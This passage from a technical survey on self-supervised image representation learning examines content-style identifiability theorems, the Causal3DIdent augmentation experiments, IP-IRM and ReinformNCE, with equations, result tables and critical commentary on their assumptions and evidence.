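| JFT-300M, 1,000 passes | 70.3% | 57.6% | 32.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| JFT-300M, 3,000 passes | 71.1% | 58.6% | 32.8% | 20.3% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| JFT-300M, 5,000 passes | 71.4% | 59.1% | 33.5% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 20.9% |

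Tomasev and colleagues find this unsurprising. These test sets are built around ImageNet, so their images probably differ more from JFT-300M than from ImageNet's training photographs.

That explanation fits some test sets better than others. After 5,000 passes on JFT-300M, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs is 5.7 points lower than with ImageNet pretraining, a relative loss of 7%. On ImageNet-C it is 11.3 points lower, a relative loss of 25%. Yet ImageNet-C consists of the same photographs with noise, blur and similar damage added, and the linear classifier was trained on ImageNet in both cases. Both encoders were trained with the same family of augmentations and the same form of loss, so a good part of the robustness to corruption must depend on the photographs used for pretraining as well as on the objective.

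The JFT-300M runs also differ in the weight of the invariance penalty. It was 2.0 in the runs of 1,000 and 5,000 passes but 1.0 in the run of 3,000, while the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.3 in all three. The run with the lighter penalty did best on ImageNet-Sketch, with 8.7% against 6.7% and 5.4%, and on ObjectNet by a smaller amount. Training length also varied, so these results don't prove that a heavier penalty does harm. But a heavier penalty should have helped on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which involve large changes of style, and it did not in these runs.

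## What augmentation can provably recover: content, style and Causal3DIdent

ReLICv2's test scores don't show directly whether its encoder kept the cow, the grass or both. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, contrastive learning keeps exactly the features that the augmentations never change. This is an identifiability theorem, a proof that training recovers the true hidden variables up to a stated ambiguity.

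### The model

Each image x comes from a list of hidden variables through a function f, much as a rendering program turns the description of a scene into a picture. The list has two parts, content c and style s:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$$

In the model, the augmented view x̃ is the original scene rendered again with new values for a random subset A of the style variables. These values are drawn from a distribution around the old ones. Content and the remaining style variables do not change.

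In ReLIC's graph, content is the cause of the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have no labels in their model, so they define content as whatever augmentation never changes. The two definitions match only if the augmentations vary everything irrelevant to the label and nothing relevant to it.

The model also drops ReLIC's assumption that content and style are independent. Content may cause style:

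$$c := f_c(u_c), \qquad s := f_s(c, u_s)$$

Here $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent noise. Content can affect style. For example, a cow makes a green background more likely because cows eat grass. An augmented view is a counterfactual that shows how the same scene would have looked if only the mechanism behind its style had been different. The arrow can't run from style to content, because changing the style would then change the content too.

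The proofs don't rely on these arrows. They hold for any joint distribution in which almost every combination of content and style has positive density, so content and style can also be correlated through a common cause, such as the country.

### Three theorems about recovering content

An encoder g block-identifies the content c if its output is ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. The output then contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else, but it may mix the individual content variables. For example, if the content is a horizontal and a vertical position, the encoder may output their sum and difference.

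The first theorem concerns generative models, which learn to produce images. If such a model has the structure described above, satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and reproduces the distribution of pairs (x, x̃) exactly, then running its renderer backwards recovers the content. The result is hard to use in practice because generative models of this kind scale poorly to complex images.

The other two theorems concern encoders trained directly, as in SimCLR. If the encoder is invertible, it is enough to minimise the average squared difference between the first $n_c$ outputs for the two views, where $n_c$ is the number of content variables. An invertible encoder can't collapse to a constant. Common encoders such as ResNet-50 aren't invertible, however, so the third theorem replaces invertibility with an entropy term. Any smooth encoder with $n_c$ outputs between 0 and 1 block-identifies the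 content if it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 \;-\; H\bigl(g(x)\bigr)$$

The left-hand term measures alignment, or how closely the outputs for two views match. The entropy H measures how evenly the outputs spread over the available range, and it reaches its maximum of 0 only when they are uniformly distributed.

Consider one content variable and one style variable, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with an augmentation that always redraws the style. An encoder with a single output could do any of the following:

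| Output | Alignment loss | Entropy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |
| c/2 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average of c and s | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| s | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last encoder satisfies both terms fully. The proof extends this reasoning to any number of variables:

1. A loss of zero is possible. Replace the first content variable by its percentile, the second by its percentile among images with the same value of the first, and so on. The results are uniform and depend only on content. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also have perfectly matching views and uniform outputs.
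2. An optimal encoder ignores style. If its output changed with some style variable near some point, there would be a positive probability of drawing two views that differ in that variable and get different outputs. The alignment loss would then be positive.
3. An optimal encoder loses no content. By an earlier result of Zimmermann and colleagues, a smooth function that turns the content into a uniform output of the same dimension is invertible.

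The third step needs a smooth encoder. In the example above, the output |2c − 1| is also uniform and ignores style, but it gives c = 0.2 and c = 0.8 the same value. The theorem excludes this function because it has a kink at c = 0.5, but neural networks built from piecewise linear units can compute such kinks exactly.

In SimCLR's loss, the numerator rewards alignment, and the denominator approximates the entropy term as the number of negatives grows. The theorem therefore covers contrastive learning in the limit, without a separate invariance penalty like ReLIC's. Under these idealised conditions, contrastive learning alone does give a guarantee, although Mitrovic and colleagues had argued that it gives none. A penalty may still help when data and negatives are limited.

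### Assumptions and how they fail

The most important assumption is that every style variable changes with positive probability, however small. The variables needn't all change at once. But if no augmentation changes the background, the background counts as content, and the theorem implies that the best possible encoder keeps it.

In theory, masking the background in 10% of the large views, as ReLICv2 does, could be enough to make the encoder discard the background completely, but rare changes have little influence on training. If the augmentation in the example redrew the style in only 1% of pairs, an encoder that outputs s would have a loss of 0.0017 instead of 0.17, which is only slightly worse than the loss of the encoder that outputs c.

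The other assumptions can fail too:

| Assumption | Example that breaks it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation leaves the content exactly as it was | A crop cuts off a cow's horns | The encoder learns to ignore horns |
| A style variable can move to any value close to its old one | A mirror flip only swaps left and right | The encoder can keep the cow's distance from the centre |
| Style variables that change together can vary separately | Zooming enlarges a cow and the tree beside it by the same factor | The encoder can keep the ratio of their sizes |
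| The image determines all hidden variables | A cow hides the calf behind it | No encoder can recover the calf |
| Augmented views could have come from the same renderer | Recolouring gives a scene colours that no original has | The encoder may use new regularities in place of content |
| Practically every combination of content and style can occur | The collection shows cows only on grass | Unless augmentation supplies other backgrounds, nothing constrains the output for a cow on sand |
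| Hidden variables are continuous | Species is a category | The entropy term can reward the encoder for adding style |
| The number of content variables is known | Nobody knows it for photographs | Too few outputs lose content, and too many admit style |

Species is discrete, so it violates the continuity assumption. If species were the only content, an encoder that kept only content would produce just seven different outputs, one for each species. The differential entropy of that distribution is −∞, so encoding a little style as well would improve the loss.

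Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, which they made by mixing five content and five style variables with a random neural network. They measured recovery by R², the share of a variable's variance that a regression can predict from the encoder's output. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings.

R² for style was 0.07 when the variables were independent and all style variables changed, but 0.80 when style depended on content. The higher figure is consistent with the theorem because style was centred on a linear function of content, so much of it could be predicted from content. Correlations among the variables also let the encoder represent content with fewer outputs and use the spare ones for style.

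### Which augmentations isolate which variables

To test ordinary image augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images with known hidden variables. Each image shows one of seven objects (teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head) above a coloured ground, lit by a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous variables describe the object's position (three), its rotation (three), the spotlight's position (one), and the hues of the object, spotlight and background (three).

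The class, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background hue are independent of one another. The object's rotation depends on its class, its position depends on its class and the spotlight's position, and its hue depends on its class and the hues of the spotlight and background. Hares, for instance, tend to blend in with their surroundings.

The experiments used a small ResNet with eight outputs and SimCLR's contrastive loss. Some encoders were trained on ordinary augmentations, and others on pairs of images rendered with different values of some hidden variables, such as the three hues. Re-rendering intervenes on those variables directly, so the comparison shows how well augmentation imitates an intervention. The class column gives accuracy (guessing would score about 14%), and the other columns give R².

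| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Re-rendered with new hues | 100% | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops (80–100% of the area) | 28% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops (8–100% of the area) | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
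| Re-rendered with new positions | 100% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image rotation | 33% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Re-rendered with new rotations | 100% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background hue perfectly and learned nothing about the object. Two crops of the same picture tend to share a background colour, which is enough to distinguish that picture from most others. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut and, with the same loss, raised class accuracy from 14% to 100%.

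Training on re-rendered pairs preserved the class every time, while training with a single augmentation often lost it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this is because augmentation creates images the renderer could never have produced. For example, each hue in the original images is a single number, but colour distortion also varies colour in other ways. This can introduce new regularities, which the encoder may use instead of the class to match the views. Rotating an image also moves the object across it, so the encoder loses information about position as well.

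They conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate the class as the only content. The table doesn't fully support this. From the distributions in the paper's appendix, one can calculate that the class alone explains about 0.28 of the variance in rotation and 0.30 of the variance in object hue. The combined augmentations therefore removed everything about object hue that the class doesn't reveal. But an R² of 0.74 or 0.56 for rotation is far above 0.28, so those encoders kept information about the object's rotation beyond what the class reveals.

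Even the results for the re-rendered pairs didn't always match the theorem. When only the hues changed, rotation was content, but the output predicted it with an R² of 0.30, about what the class alone provides. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute such losses to the limited number of negatives, which lets the model tell the pictures apart without using all the content. The layer before the output still contained much of the lost content, with an R² of about 0.7 for rotation.

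That earlier layer can also retain style. With small crops and colour distortion, the R² for predicting background hue was 0.02 from the output but 0.58 from one layer earlier, or 0.39 with linear regression. A classifier trained on that earlier layer could therefore use the background colour, which ReLIC's critic also allows.

Combining more augmentations doesn't necessarily remove more style. Adding image rotation to small crops and colour distortion raised the R² for predicting background hue from zero to 0.34, using a linear regression on the final output. Crops and rotation both make the encoder more likely to use background hue, and colour distortion, which makes it less likely to do so, no longer offset their effect.

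The shortcut isn't specific to contrastive learning. BarlowTwins uses no negatives; it rewards matching outputs for two views and penalises correlations between different output dimensions. With small crops alone, class accuracy was 15% and the R² for background hue was 1.00. With colour distortion added, the result depended on the weight of the correlation penalty. At the default weight, class accuracy was 81% and the R² for background hue was 0.85. At ten times that weight, they were 99% and 0.16.

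Combining crops with colour distortion failed to isolate the object's shape in MPI3D-real, a dataset of over a million photographs of objects moved by a robotic arm. The R² for shape was 0.00 with either crop size, while for background colour it was 0.39 with large crops and 0.75 with small ones. However, the photographs are only 64 pixels wide, and even a network trained with labels on unaugmented images reached an R² of only 0.25 for shape.

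### When one task needs what another discards

Recolouring training images may help an encoder recognise cows but prevent it from distinguishing ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. An encoder meant for many later tasks can't serve both of these if it discards colour as style. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023), Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose to store style separately instead of discarding it.

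For M kinds of augmentation, their method trains M + 1 embedding spaces, each with its own small network on top of a shared encoder. With recolouring and rotation, there are three spaces and three kinds of image pair:

| Pair | What the two views share | Space it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Different colour settings, different rotations | Content | Content space |
| Same colour settings, different rotations | Content and colour | Colour space |
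| Different colour settings, same rotation | Content and rotation | Rotation space |

Each style space is invariant to all augmentations but one. Matching the views isn't enough to separate the spaces, however, because the colour space could store the content as well. The method therefore maximises the entropy of all the spaces jointly. In the version for which Eastwood and colleagues prove a theorem, the loss is

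$$\sum_{m=0}^{M} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \phi_m(\tilde x^m) - \phi_m(\tilde x'^m)\bigr\rVert \;-\; H\bigl(\phi_0, \dots, \phi_M\bigr)$$

where $\phi_0$ is the content output and $\phi_m$ is the output for style m. Storing the content twice would make the outputs depend on each other, which lowers the joint entropy. For training on images, they add a further entropy term for the content space alone, so that the content doesn't spread across all the spaces.

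Under the theorem, $\phi_0$ recovers the content and each $\phi_m$ recovers its own style variable, in each case up to an invertible map. In addition to the earlier assumptions, the theorem requires that each style be a single number and that the content and all the styles be independent after augmentation. The independence condition holds if they were independent before augmentation, or if the augmentation sets each style to a value unrelated to the original image.

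Merely brightening a photograph does neither if some animals usually appear in brighter places than others. Eastwood and colleagues consider this kind of case the most realistic, but recovering the individual styles appears infeasible in such cases. Their theorem therefore loses much of the generality that the earlier one gained by letting content cause style.

Their experiments with a single embedding space also test how much the weight of the invariance term matters. They used coloured pictures of simple shapes, with shape as the content and colour, size, orientation and position as styles. In one set of runs, they kept SimCLR's standard balance between invariance and entropy. In the other, they raised the invariance weight λ during training whenever the invariance loss was above a small tolerance ε:

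$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta \max(0,\ L^{\text{inv}} - \varepsilon)$$

Shape had an R² of 1.0 in every run. The average for style was:

| Strength of augmentation | Standard weight | Adapted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Here the augmentations stayed the same and only the weight on the invariance term changed, so that term was clearly responsible for removing the style. ReLIC's image experiments lack this kind of controlled comparison. However, the comparison used simple pictures and measured the information in the output, not accuracy in a new environment.

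On ImageNet, Eastwood and colleagues trained one style space for spatial changes (crops and flips) and another for changes in appearance (such as colour and blur). They evaluated the encoders on 13 other tasks, training a new linear model for each. The scores are percentages, except in the spatial column, which gives 100 times the R² for predicting the positions of a bird and its body parts.

| Method and layer | ImageNet | Spatial tasks | Appearance tasks | Average of 13 tasks |
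|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, output of the small network | 56.5 | 23.8 | 67.8 | 47.9 |
| New method, same layer | 49.0 | 39.1 | 62.8 | 50.6 |
| SimCLR, encoder itself | 68.1 | 51.9 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
| New method, encoder itself | 61.7 | 47.1 | 77.6 | 62.6 |

At the output of the small network, the average improved by 2.7 points, but 1.9 of those points came from a single task, predicting the box around a bird. Results on appearance tasks got worse, although the method has a space meant to preserve appearance.

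The encoder itself, which people normally use, lost 6.3 points. Fine-tuning an existing SimCLR encoder with the new loss avoided this decline but raised its average by only 0.1 points. The ordinary encoder already retained much of the style that its output discarded, so the additional spaces had less to preserve.

### Results with weaker or different assumptions

Cropping an image can slightly shift a cow's position, even if position matters to a later task. In *Variance Fingerprints*, Smith (2026) allows for this by requiring only that the content's average over many views stays the same for each image. The method also separates the individual content variables, whereas the earlier theorem allows an encoder to mix them.

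It does so by giving each image its own recorded augmentation strength. Suppose that at strength s, the horizontal position has variance $e^s$ and the vertical position has variance $e^{2s}$. At s = 0, both variances are 1, so the sum and difference of the positions are uncorrelated. At s = 1, the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, so the sum and difference are correlated. An encoder that outputs sums and differences would therefore violate the model's requirement that content variables fluctuate independently for every image.

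Smith proves that this identifies each variable up to order, scale and a constant shift, provided that no two variances respond to the strengths in the same way. The theorem also assumes Gaussian fluctuations and sufficiently varied images and strengths. In synthetic tests, the learner recovered the variables almost perfectly. The image tests used augmentations designed around known factors, which is much easier than finding the relevant factors in photographs.

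Another approach uses several domains with different styles. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) identifies content and style without assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent. It still requires the styles to vary enough between domains, so researchers have to find suitable data instead of choosing augmentations.

*Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the entropy term as well as the views, and can fail when a different term is used to prevent collapse. The paper studies losses that push representations towards a Gaussian distribution. In its examples, which use finite models of scenes, an encoder that keeps only the scene can't match that distribution well. Including some irrelevant variation improves the match more than it worsens alignment, so the encoder with the lowest loss includes some.

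Common augmentations are also hard to fit into these models. *Position* (2025), which calls for a more empirical identifiability theory, argues that the usual descriptions of hidden variables are too simple to capture heavy crops. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a survey, adds that the content theorem depends on views that the user designs. For views that come with the data, researchers must justify the assumptions case by case.

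### From recovered content to a new environment

Recovering content is not in itself an out-of-distribution result. The theorem describes what an encoder represents, without mentioning a label or a test environment. To connect the two, we have to assume, as ReLIC does, that p(y | c) is the same in every environment. If the encoder outputs h(c) there too, a classifier w on top of it has the average loss

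$$R^e(w \circ g) = \int p^e(c) \int p(y \mid c)\; \ell\bigl(w(h(c)), y\bigr)\, dy\, dc$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Only $p^e(c)$, the distribution of content, can then differ between environments. A change in style, or in its correlation with content, has no effect.

This requires the augmentations to vary every feature whose link to the label may change. Otherwise c includes some of those features, and p(y | c) won't stay the same. As with ReLIC's theorem, nothing guarantees that the encoder works on images outside the range of the training views.

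Even when all this holds, using only content isn't always best. On the coloured digits, colour predicts the pooled training labels ten points better than shape does, so ignoring it helps only where colour becomes less reliable than shape. Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise note that style can improve predictions, and that relying on content alone is optimal when style may change adversarially.

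Their experiments don't test such a change. In Causal3DIdent, the test pictures follow the same distribution as the training pictures, so hares blend in with their surroundings in both. A direct test would be to train a classifier on these pictures and then show it hares that stand out.

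## IP-IRM: finding environments inside unlabelled data

An encoder can keep information about the grass in a photograph of a cow because no augmentation changes the grass. *Self-Supervised Learning Disentangled Group Representation as Feature* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that tries to find such features from the data. (This is a different team from the one behind RICE.) The algorithm, Iterative Partition-based Invariant Risk Minimization (IP-IRM), repeatedly splits unlabelled images into two subsets, treats the subsets as environments, and adds the IRM penalty to a contrastive loss. The images don't need environment tags either.

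### Features that augmentation leaves mixed together

Wang and colleagues sorted the features of a SimCLR encoder into those that respond to augmentation and those that don't. On STL10, a dataset with ten classes of objects, a classifier that used only the responsive features was almost as accurate as one that used all of them. In another network, they found filters that mixed a motorcycle's tyres, its motor and the background.

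The IP-IRM paper argues that self-supervised encoders do worse than supervised ones at classification because they train on a narrower range of variation. A supervised classifier has to give the same answer for many photographs of cows, which differ in pose, lighting and ground, so each photograph works like an augmented view of the others. Self-supervised training has only the augmentations programmed into it.

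Other work supports the diagnosis. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) found that two such methods, MoCo and PIRL, learn to ignore occlusion (part of an object being hidden) but not changes of viewpoint or differences between members of one category. According to *A Contrastive Objective for Learning Disentangled Representations*, standard augmentations can even make a representation less invariant across domains. Even invariance to the augmentations themselves isn't certain, since *ArCL* gives an example of a representation that has an arbitrarily small contrastive loss but performs very differently under different augmentations.

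### One round on coloured digits

Let P be a split of the images into two subsets, and let $X_k$ contain the representations of the images in subset k. The contrastive loss within that subset is

$$L(\phi, \theta, k, P) = \sum_{x \in X_k} -\log \frac{\exp(\theta\, x^\top x^*)}{\sum_{x' \in X_k \cup X^* \setminus x} \exp(\theta\, x^\top x')}$$

where x\* is the augmented view of x and X\* contains all the augmented views for the subset. The negatives therefore come only from the same subset. The number θ is always 1 and serves the same purpose as the fixed classifier in IRMv1, except that it multiplies similarities instead of predictions.

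The algorithm runs as a loop:

1. Put all the images into one subset and train the encoder φ, which is ordinary contrastive learning.
2. Keep the encoder fixed and search for the split on which it does worst:
$$P^* = \arg\max_P \sum_{k=1}^{2} \Bigl[L(\phi, 1, k, P) + \lambda_2 \bigl\lVert \nabla_{\theta=1} L(\phi, \theta, k, P)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$
3. Add this split to the list 𝒫 of all splits found so far, and retrain the encoder on the whole list:
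$$\min_\phi \sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \Bigl[L(\phi, 1, k, P) + \lambda_1 \bigl\lVert \nabla_{\theta=1} L(\phi, \theta, k, P)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$
4. Go back to step 2.

During the search, an image can belong partly to each subset, and the program rounds these partial memberships at the end. For the coloured digits, Wang and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.2 and λ₂ to 0.5 and looked for a new split every 30 passes through the data.

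Suppose there are four images, a red 0, a red 1, a green 0 and a green 1, and the encoder represents colour more strongly than shape. It gives each image the vector (√2 · colour, digit), with red and 0 coded as +1 and green and 1 as −1. An image then has a similarity of 3 with its own augmented view, 1 with the other digit of the same colour, −1 with the same digit in the other colour, and −3 with the image that differs in both. There are three ways to form two pairs. The table gives averages per image and counts one view of each rival:

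| Split | Similarity to the rival | Loss | Gradient | Loss + 0.5 × squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red / green | 1 | 0.127 | −0.238 | 0.155 |
| 0 / 1 | −1 | 0.018 | −0.072 | 0.021 |
| Red 0 and green 1 / red 1 and green 0 | −3 | 0.002 | −0.015 | 0.003 |

The search picks the split by colour, because this encoder represents images of the same colour most similarly. Within either subset, colour adds 2 to every similarity, and this constant cancels in the softmax, so only shape can lower the loss during retraining. Doubling shape's contribution to the similarities, from 1 to 2, would reduce the loss on this split from 0.127 to 0.018. If shape were strengthened further, the next search would split the images by digit. On real coloured digits, Wang and colleagues found splits by colour, by digit and by the slant of the handwriting.

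The example compares only splits into equal halves. Leaving all four images together would score 0.193, more than any split, because each image would then be contrasted with three others instead of one. The formula as written therefore needs a correction for subset size. In the paper's appendix, the argument includes such a correction by comparing the average difference between images within each subset.

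The penalty adds less to this round than the choice of negatives does. For a single image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\Big|_{\theta=1} = \sum_{x'} p(x')\, x^\top x' - x^\top x^*$$

where p(x′) is the softmax probability of candidate x′. This is zero when the encoder is certain of the right answer, but also when all the similarities are equal and the encoder can't distinguish anything. A heavy penalty can therefore interfere with learning. Wang and colleagues got their best accuracies with both weights between 0.2 and 0.5, and accuracy dropped sharply at λ₁ = 1.

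### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that the loop ends with a fully disentangled representation. They define this using group theory, where a group is a set of reversible changes that one can combine, such as turning the hue by any angle. This definition requires the encoder to be equivariant, so that changing a digit from red to green changes its vector in a corresponding way. It also requires the vector to divide into blocks, with colour changes affecting only the colour block and digit changes only the digit block.

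A disentangled encoder therefore keeps colour, whereas IRM would discard colour when its link to the label varies. Wang and colleagues expect a later classifier to give the colour block no weight, because it doesn't help.

The IP-IRM theorem concerns the changes that augmentation doesn't cover. For each such change, the images can be divided into two halves that differ by it. By the theorem, the representation is fully disentangled if and only if the contrastive loss is invariant across the two halves in every such division. Each round of the IP-IRM loop should separate one more change, and since the number of changes is finite, the process must end.

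This requires that some combination of changes can turn any image into any other. The argument that the search finds a split along a single attribute also assumes that each attribute has two values and that practically all combinations of them appear in the data. A collection with no cows on sand breaks this assumption, and strong correlations make it less plausible. Wang and colleagues displayed the splits for a full set of digits that they had coloured evenly, so colour and digit were uncorrelated.

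The proof of equivariance is weak because it shows only that minimising the contrastive loss gives different images different vectors. A table that assigned each image a random vector would do the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that having distinct vectors doesn't imply equivariance and use it as an approximation.

The practical algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. The proof treats the vectors that a view is compared with as the classifier, and requires one set of them to be optimal in both subsets. Training checks only whether a single number, θ, is optimal. Kamath and colleagues had shown that, in supervised learning, this simplification can fail to exclude spurious features.

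A high score in the search also doesn't prove that anything is entangled. The encoder in the example already has separate coordinates for colour and digit, and its loss is the same in the red and green halves, as the theorem requires. The search still finds a split by colour because its objective increases with the loss in each half and has no term for the difference between the two losses.

### Results on familiar data

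Most of the experiments test the encoder on images like those it trained on. STL10 has 113,000 images and CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small images in 100 classes. The table shows accuracy without and with IP-IRM after 400 passes through the data. A k-NN classifier assigns each image to the class of its nearest neighbours in the representation. DCL and HCL are versions of contrastive learning that handle negatives better, and HCL gives extra weight to negatives that resemble the image.

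| Base method | STL10, k-NN | STL10, linear | CIFAR-100, k-NN | CIFAR-100, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 73.6% → 79.7% | 78.9% → 84.4% | 54.9% → 59.1% | 66.6% → 69.6% |
| DCL | 78.8% → 81.5% | 82.6% → 85.4% | 57.3% → 58.4% | 68.6% → 68.8% |
| HCL | 80.1% → 84.3% | 87.6% → 87.8% | 59.6% → 60.1% | 69.2% → 70.0% |

IP-IRM helps in every column, but with a linear classifier on STL10 it adds 5.5 points to SimCLR and only 0.2 to HCL. The coloured digits suggest that this is because splitting the images by their most prominent feature leaves each image with negatives that resemble it, which HCL is already designed to provide. Much of the gain over SimCLR may therefore come from harder negatives and not from the invariance penalty. Harder negatives can't be the whole explanation, though, because IP-IRM adds 4.2 points to HCL on STL10 with a k-NN classifier.

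After 1,000 passes through the training data, SimCLR with IP-IRM reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72.2% for its baseline. Both runs used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. A supervised network scored 73.7% without MixUp and 74.2% with it.

Wang and colleagues also measured disentanglement directly. On the coloured digits, the average over five metrics was 0.906 for IP-IRM, 0.873 for SimCLR and 0.891 for the best of five variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and reconstruct images. A linear classifier predicted digit and colour with an average accuracy of 92.1% from IP-IRM's representation and 86.3% from SimCLR's. Wang and colleagues did not reverse the colours in these tests, so the results don't show whether a digit classifier would stay accurate when colour becomes misleading.

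On Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects, the comparison with VAEs depends on which attributes are evaluated. For size, type and viewing angle, IP-IRM scored 0.672 and the best VAE 0.545. With the three colour attributes included, IP-IRM scored 0.562 and the VAEs between 0.605 and 0.704. Wang and colleagues left colour out of the main comparison because the standard augmentations distort it. That is fair to the algorithm, but the lower score with colour included means that IP-IRM didn't recover the features augmentation had removed. Its main advantage over VAEs is that it is feasible for large collections of images, as the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) also points out.

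IP-IRM's advantage over MoCo-v2 on new classification tasks was largest when labels were scarce. With five labelled images per class, IP-IRM averaged 69.4% accuracy over ten datasets, against 67.2% for MoCo-v2. With 20 images per class the gap was one point, and with the full training sets it was 0.6 points, the latter averaged over eleven datasets.

### Animals in new contexts

The out-of-distribution test uses NICO, a collection of photographs labelled by both object and context. Wang and colleagues chose ten kinds of animals and ten contexts for each. They used seven of the contexts in training, keeping all the images from the most common context and progressively smaller shares of the others, down to 2% for the rarest. If every context started with the same number of images, the most common would make up 48% of the training images. The most common context differs between animals as far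 as possible. For example, it is grass for dogs and beaches for horses.

The test set has 50 images for each familiar context and 100 for each of the three new ones, for a total of 6,500. For dogs, the new contexts are at home, in the street and on snow. The encoders trained for 200 passes over ImageNet without labels.

| Base method | ImageNet | ImageNet with IP-IRM | NICO | NICO with IP-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
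| SimCLR | 63.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.3% | 67.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| SimSiam | 68.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

IP-IRM improves each method more on NICO than on ImageNet, as one would expect if it made the encoder less dependent on backgrounds. This pattern is clearer than it was for ReLICv2.

The SimSiam result is the best evidence for the penalty itself. The gain on NICO is 4.2 points, the largest in the table. SimSiam only compares two views of the same image and uses no negatives, so splitting the images can't give it harder negatives. The losses of the two subsets also add up to the loss of the whole set. Without the penalty, the splits would therefore change essentially nothing.

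The evidence is still thin, because the table gives one number per method and no spread over repeated runs. Wang and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point during training. They describe no separate validation set for NICO, so they apparently also used the test images to decide when to stop. Their score combines familiar and new contexts, so a method could score higher by handling rare familiar contexts better without improving on new ones.

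Wang and colleagues also gained over ten points by using the labels to train a linear map of the representation and then classifying by nearest neighbours, instead of using an ordinary classifier. The choice of base method makes a bigger difference than IP-IRM does. MoCo-v2 without IP-IRM is seven points more accurate on NICO than SimSiam with IP-IRM, although it is less accurate on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues set their ImageNet runs to add a new split every 50 passes, so 200 passes allow about three, far fewer than full disentanglement of natural photographs would take. Each additional split also lengthens training, and in the runs with MixUp they kept only five at a time.

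### Contrastive learning with known environments

When the environments are known, there is no need to search for splits. Zare and Van Nguyen (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving Domain Invariance in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, combine a contrastive loss with risk extrapolation, the approach introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). They call the result ReinformNCE. In the common form of risk extrapolation, which Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, also use, the penalty is the variance of the loss between environments. With a contrastive loss $L^e$ for each of n environments, the objective is then

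$$\min_\phi\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e} L^e(\phi) + \eta\, \mathrm{Var}_e\bigl[L^e(\phi)\bigr]$$

where η is the weight of the penalty. Losses of 0.2 and 0.6 in two environments have a variance of 0.04, while 0.4 in both gives zero at the same average. IRM asks whether the same classifier is optimal everywhere, and this penalty asks whether the task is equally hard everywhere.

Equal difficulty across environments is a questionable goal for a contrastive loss. A camera that always photographs the same meadow produces pictures that are hard to tell apart, so the contrastive loss on them will be high even if the encoder ignores the meadow. The penalty would then push the encoder to change for no good reason, perhaps by doing worse on the other cameras' pictures.

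Zare and Van Nguyen report these accuracies under distribution shift:

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 17.1% | 60.6% |
| Self-supervised learning | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| ReinformNCE | 68.2% | 77.9% |

They conclude that self-supervised representations are more robust than supervised ones but still suffer from domain shifts. But on the coloured digits, the self-supervised accuracy of 52.8% is barely better than guessing between two labels. The supervised network scores worse only because it follows a colour rule that is reversed at test time. An encoder that had lost both colour and shape would score 50% and also look more robust than the supervised network.

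ReinformNCE's 68.2% is a real improvement, similar to the 66.9% that IRM reached with labels. If the training environments are the standard ones, it is unclear what information the penalty uses. Without the labels, the environments differ only by five percentage points in how often colour agrees with shape. Two sets of images this similar should have nearly equal contrastive losses under almost any encoder, which leaves little variance to penalise. The standard Waterbirds training set, by contrast, is a single collection, so somebody has to decide how to divide it into domains.

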